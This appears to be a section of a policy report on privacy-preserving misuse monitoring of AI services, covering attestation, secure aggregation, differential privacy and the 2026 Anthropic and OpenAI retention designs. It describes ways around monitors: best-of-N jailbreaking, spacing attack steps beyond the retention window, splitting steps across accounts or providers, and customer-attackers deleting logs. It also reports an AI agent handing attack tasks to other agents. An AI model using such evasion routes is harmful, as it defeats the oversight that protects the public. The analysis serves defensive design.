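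Reviewers also need to confirm that the published code is what the server runs, and current practice is poor. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch et al., 2026) examined 115 deployments that use trusted execution environments. Developers had published both the source code and a reference to compare it with for only 27 of them. The researchers could reproduce the fingerprint for ten of those 27, and for three of the ten they needed unpublished information from the developers. They also interviewed 12 developers who work with Intel's older SGX, and only one called reproducibility a priority. Most of the deployments were SGX projects too, so the results don't show how AI services would perform.

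Publishing the monitor also lets attackers practise against it, so the provider may want to keep parts of it secret. Confidential hardware does not resolve this conflict.

A public log of attested updates would make it harder to change the monitor secretly. But Abelson and colleagues point out that a scanner may need daily updates when its opponents keep adapting, which leaves reviewers little time. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the challenges of these designs.

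Rate limits can prevent mass searches. If the approved code allows at most 1,000 alerts a day from 10 million requests, the operator can't get a list of everyone who mentions a protest. However, finding a journalist's source might take only one alert.

Sending the customer a fuller copy of every alert is probably the best additional safeguard for businesses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes such an arrangement for Private Safety Processing. If the bank's assistant started producing alerts about union organising, the bank could see that the monitor had a new target. The arrangement also partly meets Abelson and colleagues' condition that users of scanning systems should eventually learn what the scan found. It is less suitable for consumer services, where telling a user about each alert could help an attacker avoid the next one.

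### Counting without individual records

A provider can check whether a model is drifting and how often it makes mistakes without identifying anyone. Secure aggregation lets participants report their combined total while keeping their own numbers private. Suppose three hospitals want to tell a vendor how many patients over 70 they have in total. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Every result is the remainder after division by 101.

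| Hospital | Patients over 70 | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +50, +30 | 92 |
| B | 7 | −50, +80 | 37 |
| C | 20 | −30, −80 | 11 |
| Total | 39 | 0 | 39 |

The vendor sees three random-looking numbers, but when it adds them, the masks cancel. If one hospital goes offline before sending its number, the others' masks no longer cancel. Handling this can take several rounds of messages, which is awkward when the participants are millions of phones.

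*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a Google system in which each phone sends one encrypted message. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total but not any individual phone's contribution. The calculation also runs inside a trusted execution environment. With both protections, a flaw in the hardware alone would not expose anyone's data. Google plans to use the system to measure how well on-device safety classifiers work on Android.

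Exact totals can still reveal something about a person. If the number of patients over 70 rises from 150 to 151 after one admission, the vendor learns the new patient's age group. Differential privacy, which some of the word-replacement systems also use, limits this by adding noise to the totals. Including or excluding any one person can then change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

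Participants can each add noise to their own data, but then the errors accumulate. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes an earlier system of this kind, which took weeks to find words missing from a phone keyboard. If the server looked at individual reports, the privacy guarantee was only ε = 10 per phone per day. The newer system processes the data in a protected environment and found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

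#### The hospital's drift index

The vendor of the hospital's classifier could calculate the population stability index for age from noisy counts of patients in each age group. In the earlier example, the index was 0.063. If the hospital had 500 patients last month, the true counts would be 200, 150 and 150. For ε = 1, the hospital adds a random whole number, usually between −3 and 3, to each count. The vendor might receive 201, 148 and 152, which give an index of 0.065.

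The table compares the typical error from this noise with the variation from having a limited sample of patients. Each patient appears in the counts for all forty inputs, so protecting the whole record at ε = 1 requires about forty times as much noise in each count.

| Patients | Sampling variation | Noise, one input | Noise, all forty inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.025 | Too large to be useful |
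| 500 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | About 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | About 0.01 |

Monitoring age alone would therefore work well with 500 patients, but the noise from monitoring all forty inputs would be larger than the drift. Ten similar hospitals could combine their counts through secure aggregation to reach 5,000 patients. But a ten-point shift at only one of them would appear as a one-point shift in the total, so a faulty laboratory could easily go unnoticed. The hospital could instead report a few important inputs and check the rest itself.

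The noise is also a problem when groups are small. With ten age groups and 50 patients, the noise for a single input would raise the average index produced by chance from about 0.18 to roughly 0.25, enough to suggest a large change when nothing has changed.

Measuring accuracy is easier because the hospital can report one count of correct predictions. With 140 outcomes, the noise at ε = 1 would typically shift the estimate by about one percentage point, which is much less than the sampling error.

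#### Summaries written by a model

Unlike ages, conversations don't come in ready-made groups, so a model has to classify them first. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. Claude summarises conversations, groups similar ones and analyses the groups. Willison (2024) writes in a post also titled *Clio* that the system is meant to remove private details long before anyone sees the results.

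Clio can find problems that nobody has defined in advance. *What LLM Users Want* reports that Clio found many people getting round Anthropic's safety classifier for sexually explicit role-play. It also found groups of conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged or missed. But Clio relies on a model to recognise and omit private details, which is a much weaker safeguard than a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal. The model also has to read the conversations in plaintext.

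Google combines classification by a language model with differential privacy. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how this works for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech. Phones whose owners have opted in encrypt some transcripts and specify which processing steps the server may use. A key server inside a trusted execution environment releases the decryption keys only to those steps. A small language model then sorts the transcripts into topics, such as reminders or business meetings, and only the noisy count for each topic leaves the protected environment.

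Developers can change the model's instructions without weakening the guarantee, because the noise limits any one user's effect on the counts. Even a question designed to single out one person would reveal very little about them. This answers the search-tool objection much better than limiting the size of alerts does. Google has also published the software in a form that outsiders can rebuild. But the transcripts' secrecy depends on AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the technologies that the TEE.fail attack defeated.

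The privacy guarantee protects attackers as well as ordinary users. If 100 more people than usual ask about making a weapon, the counts will show the increase but not who asked. The increase could be almost invisible if one person asks 100 times, because each user's influence on the counts is limited. A provider can use such statistics to improve a classifier, but it needs individual alerts to stop an attacker.

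## Retained logs, customer-held logs and zero retention

Noisy totals can't identify an attacker, so a provider that wants to stop one needs some record of what individual customers did. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how much of that record the provider has to hold. The argument for holding it runs as follows:

1. Some serious misuse shows only across many requests.
2. To find it, a provider has to store the content of requests for a period.
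3. The provider has to be able to read what it has stored.
4. Therefore, a provider can't offer its strongest models with zero data retention.

Both companies accept that some attacks span many requests, and the evidence supports this. The claim that the provider must be able to read the log is weaker, because by December each company had a design in which the customer can hold the log and software reads it, but the provider's staff do not.

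### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for approved partners. The company required 30 days' retention of prompts and answers for both models, on every platform that offered them. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to switch retention on to use the new models. Anthropic already kept data from consumers and most businesses, so the rule made no difference to them.

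Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

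#### Does the provider need the text?

Anthropic justifies the rule partly by citing best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. This is a poor argument for storing text, because counting the safety classifier's alarms would expose the attacker. If a classifier blocks 90% of 300 variations, it raises 270 alarms on one account. Anthropic already keeps the classifier results needed for this count, even for customers with zero data retention.

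Espionage and data extortion are better examples, because each step can look harmless. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that in September Anthropic described an operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. OpenAI gives a similar example of a person who asks about a company's weakness and later about remote access. If neither question raises an alarm, counting alarms will not detect the pattern.

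No system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out. For such requests, a monitor could keep a short summary or a vector instead of the full text. Researchers have reconstructed prompts from a model's internal vectors, so a stored vector may be almost as sensitive as the text. A summary is safer, but it contains only what somebody thought to record. When a provider discovers a new attack technique, it can search 30 days of stored text for earlier uses, but old summaries may omit the details it needs.

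Stored text is therefore very useful for finding unfamiliar attacks, but much less necessary for finding familiar ones. Neither company seems to have published how many attacks it found in stored logs after other checks had missed them. Anthropic doesn't explain on its policy page why it chose 30 days. If an attacker waits 31 days between steps, the log never contains two of them at once.

#### How customers reacted

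Many companies had chosen Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers, because Amazon Web Services (AWS) kept their data from those developers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that to use Anthropic's new models, customers had to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff could review flagged content. A bank using these models therefore had to add Anthropic to the list of companies that handle its customers' data, amend contracts and review the legal basis for each use.

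US law requires a contract called a business associate agreement before a supplier can handle a hospital's patient data, but a hospital that had one with AWS didn't necessarily have one with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, also complained that the data-sharing setting went live at the same time as the models, without notice to security teams.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models to comply with a US export-control directive. The retention rule still applied when access returned. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

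In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same, but called retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests.

### Moving the log to the customer

OpenAI didn't do the same. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. For customers with zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI counts only the customer-hosted version as zero data retention.

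Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Neither seems to have appeared by early December.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's work with more than 100 organisations, one of them a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The banks wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. With EFS, a bank can keep the log in its own cloud storage, and automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

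Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. It works with Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet with Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays within its systems.

The table compares Anthropic's default rule with the two alternatives.

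| | Anthropic's 30-day default | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Public beta | Last known to be in tests with early customers |
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or the cloud company | In the customer's cloud storage | With the customer, or with OpenAI in a planned option |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, though eligible customers can manage their own | The customer | The customer, at least when OpenAI stores the content |
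| What software reads it | Automated safety systems | Monitoring run by Anthropic, AWS or Google | OpenAI's automated safety systems |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer in full, and OpenAI by category and severity |
| Can the provider's staff read it? | Flagged content only | No | Only what the customer shares |
| Exceptions | Longer storage of flagged content or where the law requires it | On Bedrock, AWS may store and review suspected child sexual abuse material | OpenAI keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for manual review |

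The EFS column assumes that the customer has turned on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. These are separate options, so a bank that chooses only the storage may not get the other protections. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the bank pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

The default has also changed on Bedrock. In June, the data had to leave AWS. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now states that AWS stores the data itself, doesn't share it with the models' developers and may have its own staff review flagged requests. One fewer company can therefore read a bank's prompts, but the bank still has to trust AWS.

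#### Is a customer-held log zero retention?

Anthropic says EFS gives the same privacy as a zero-retention policy. Popular AI (2026) objects in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that whether a compulsory copy exists is a separate question from where it is stored. Both are right in a sense. The provider can truthfully promise that it keeps no copy, but someone has to guard a log that wouldn't exist under ordinary zero retention. If a bank's 5,000 employees each sent 20 requests a day, a thief who got into the log after 30 days could read about three million exchanges.

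A customer-held log also doesn't prove that the provider has kept no other copy, and no outside test could rule one out.

Some data usually remains even under ordinary zero retention. Willing advises buyers to ask about metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts. In Bedrock's strictest mode, AWS writes no request or response to permanent storage, but customers lose features that depend on saved data, such as running a long request in the background.

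#### The months without a log

Anthropic has given eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable models until they can move to EFS. On Bedrock, it runs until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all covered traffic for up to 30 days. Customers may use zero retention for their own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still check all traffic.

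The clearest evidence against the argument's conclusion is that Anthropic, which called retention essential, has offered some of its strongest models without it since September. This exception suggests that Anthropic considers the risk acceptable for some customers, at least for a few months. It doesn't show that logs are useless, since a large bank using a model internally is a much smaller risk than an unknown customer. A more defensible conclusion would be that a provider shouldn't offer its strongest models with zero retention to customers it knows little about.

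### How software reads data that staff can't

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises the question of whether the two companies can read the conversations they monitor. A monitor has to decrypt a conversation to read it, wherever the conversation is stored, so if the monitor belongs to OpenAI, then in one sense OpenAI can read the data.

Cloud companies usually keep customer-held keys in a key service, and the customer decides which programs may ask the service to decrypt data. The customer can see each request in a log and can withdraw permission later. But while a program has permission, it receives plaintext, and an engineer who can change the program could read that plaintext too.

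The promise that staff can't see the content therefore depends on where the monitor runs. There are at least four possibilities:

| Where the monitor runs | What stops the provider's staff from reading the content |
|---|---|
| The provider's ordinary servers | Company policy and access controls |
| The cloud company's servers | The separation between the two companies, but the cloud company's own staff are held back only by its rules |
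| The customer's own servers | The customer's access controls, if the software can send out only alerts |
| A trusted execution environment | Hardware isolation, if attestation covers the monitor and its instructions |

EFS on Bedrock and Google Cloud fits the second row. The best clue about Anthropic's own platform is a remark by Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, that monitoring would be "done via automated systems we provide to you". This could mean software that runs in the customer's environment or a service that Anthropic runs.

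OpenAI hasn't confirmed in its preview that Private Safety Processing uses the confidential hardware that Tetali has argued for. Until OpenAI publishes the white paper, a bank should treat the promise as a policy that OpenAI's staff follow, not as a technical limit on what they can do.

Neither system protects prompts while the main model is answering them. Protecting them at that stage would need a separate method, such as OpenAI's pilot of Private Inference on confidential hardware.

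### Who should receive the alert?

Suppose someone steals a bank clerk's login and uses the assistant to plan an attack on the bank's network. Anthropic gives this kind of theft as a main reason for monitoring, because the traffic comes from a genuine customer's account and only unusual behaviour reveals the thief. Sending the alert to the bank works well in this case because the bank can phone the clerk, lock the account and read the full conversation, all more quickly than Anthropic could.

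Under EFS, each alert is a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security staff can collect it from their cloud storage and look up the conversation in their own log. This fails if the thief has also taken over the bank's cloud administrator account, because the thief could then read the log and delete the alerts.

#### The customer is the attacker

Suppose a criminal group sets up a software company and buys access to Claude. Under EFS, the group would receive the alerts about its own activities and learn which ones looked suspicious. It would also control the log, so it could delete or alter records, or withdraw the decryption key, before the monitor had read the records.

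Anthropic can respond in part by limiting EFS to eligible organisations, and its real-time classifiers can still block individual requests. But Anthropic didn't make clear in its announcement whether it also receives alerts about patterns across requests. If it doesn't, nobody outside the criminal group would learn of a pattern the real-time classifiers missed.

OpenAI has a better answer, because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the account without the customer's help. That still requires the log to be complete and unaltered. A provider could check for missing records by comparing the number in the log with the number of requests it served. It could detect altered records by keeping a short cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange. If the log was incomplete or unreadable, the provider could stop serving the customer. Neither company's announcement included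 such checks.

#### An attack spread over several customers

An attacker with stolen logins from five companies can use each login for one step of an attack. Each company's log then contains a single harmless-looking step, and no company can see the others' logs. This is the best remaining argument for letting one party read everything. Anthropic made the same point in defending its original rule, saying that detection requires comparing data across time and accounts.

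A monitor with access to several customers' logs could in principle connect the steps, but customers who want their data kept apart might not agree. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement whether EFS compares data between customers. Comparing data across platforms would be particularly difficult, since data on Bedrock stays with AWS and data on Google Cloud stays with Google.

OpenAI would receive alerts from all five companies only if each step was suspicious enough to raise one. Even then, the category and severity in each alert would give OpenAI little basis for connecting them. If 2,000 business customers each produced one harmless low-severity cyber alert a month, OpenAI would receive more than 300 harmless alerts in five days, and the five real ones would look no different.

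A provider could add a little more information to each alert, such as a scrambled identifier for the system under attack. Five alerts with the same identifier would stand out. But each addition makes the alert more revealing, and the provider might learn from the identifier which company a bank was investigating or planning to buy.

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI each kept complete central logs, an attacker who divided the steps of an attack between their models would escape detection unless the companies shared what they found.

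#### A wrongly suspended account

Most alerts about rare misuse are false, so some innocent customers will lose access. Suppose a law firm asks about malware for a client that has been hacked, and OpenAI suspends its account after an alert in the most serious category. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation, so they can't see the mistake. The firm can investigate in its own system and send OpenAI the relevant text, but that text may be legally privileged, in which case the firm would have to choose between keeping it confidential and trying to regain access to the model.

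OpenAI couldn't easily tell whether the firm had sent the whole conversation either, although stored fingerprints would help. Using an independent reviewer bound by the same confidentiality rules as the firm might be better than sending the text to OpenAI.

Under EFS, the firm's own cleared staff examine the alert first, which should prevent some of these mistakes. Anthropic adopted this approach because many regulated customers can't let outsiders see such material. But it means the customer judges its own conduct, which is reasonable for a law firm but useless against the criminal group.

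Gogia said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in one respect, because the customer can hold the content and also receives the alert. In Gogia's view, zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer. A large bank has a security team for this work, but a small company may not.

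### Laws that require records and laws that limit them

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it goes on sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The hospital's classifier would probably count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside approval, as would the bank's assistant if it helped to assess whether individuals qualify for credit.

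The Act requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't require every prompt to be stored with the provider. Much of the record could consist of times, versions, errors and results. If the bank holds the log, the bank is mainly responsible for keeping it, and a 30-day retention period would be too short on its own.

Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it sets no period for storing users' prompts.

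The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the bank and the hospital need to check which dates now apply to them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. It doesn't cover trade secrets as such, and it has no general ban on 30-day logs. Willing's report that regulated companies couldn't adopt Fable 5 because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too broad. The Next Web's description of provider-held logs as awkward to approve is more accurate.

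A provider could justify keeping a log by showing that security requires it. EFS makes that harder, at least for logs the provider holds. If Anthropic can detect the same attacks while the customer holds the data, a regulator might reasonably ask why Anthropic needs to hold any other customer's data.

#### Court orders

A court can also require a company to keep data that it has promised to delete. In 2025, the court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never stored their data. The strongest practical advantage of zero retention is that the company has no logs to hand over.

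Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether a court could reach customer-held logs in a case against the provider. The answer may depend on who controls the data. The customer chooses the storage and holds the keys, which suggests a court should turn to the customer first. But the provider's software can read the log, and the opposing party might argue that this gives the provider some control. The customer could also be sued, and would then have to preserve a month of prompts.

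The US CLOUD Act also concerns European customers because it lets American authorities demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Farris raised this concern about Anthropic's logs in June. EFS lets a German bank move its log to Amazon or Google storage, but these companies are American too. The bank could make a demand harder to carry out by keeping its keys outside the cloud, but it would still have to let the monitor decrypt the log for monitoring to work.
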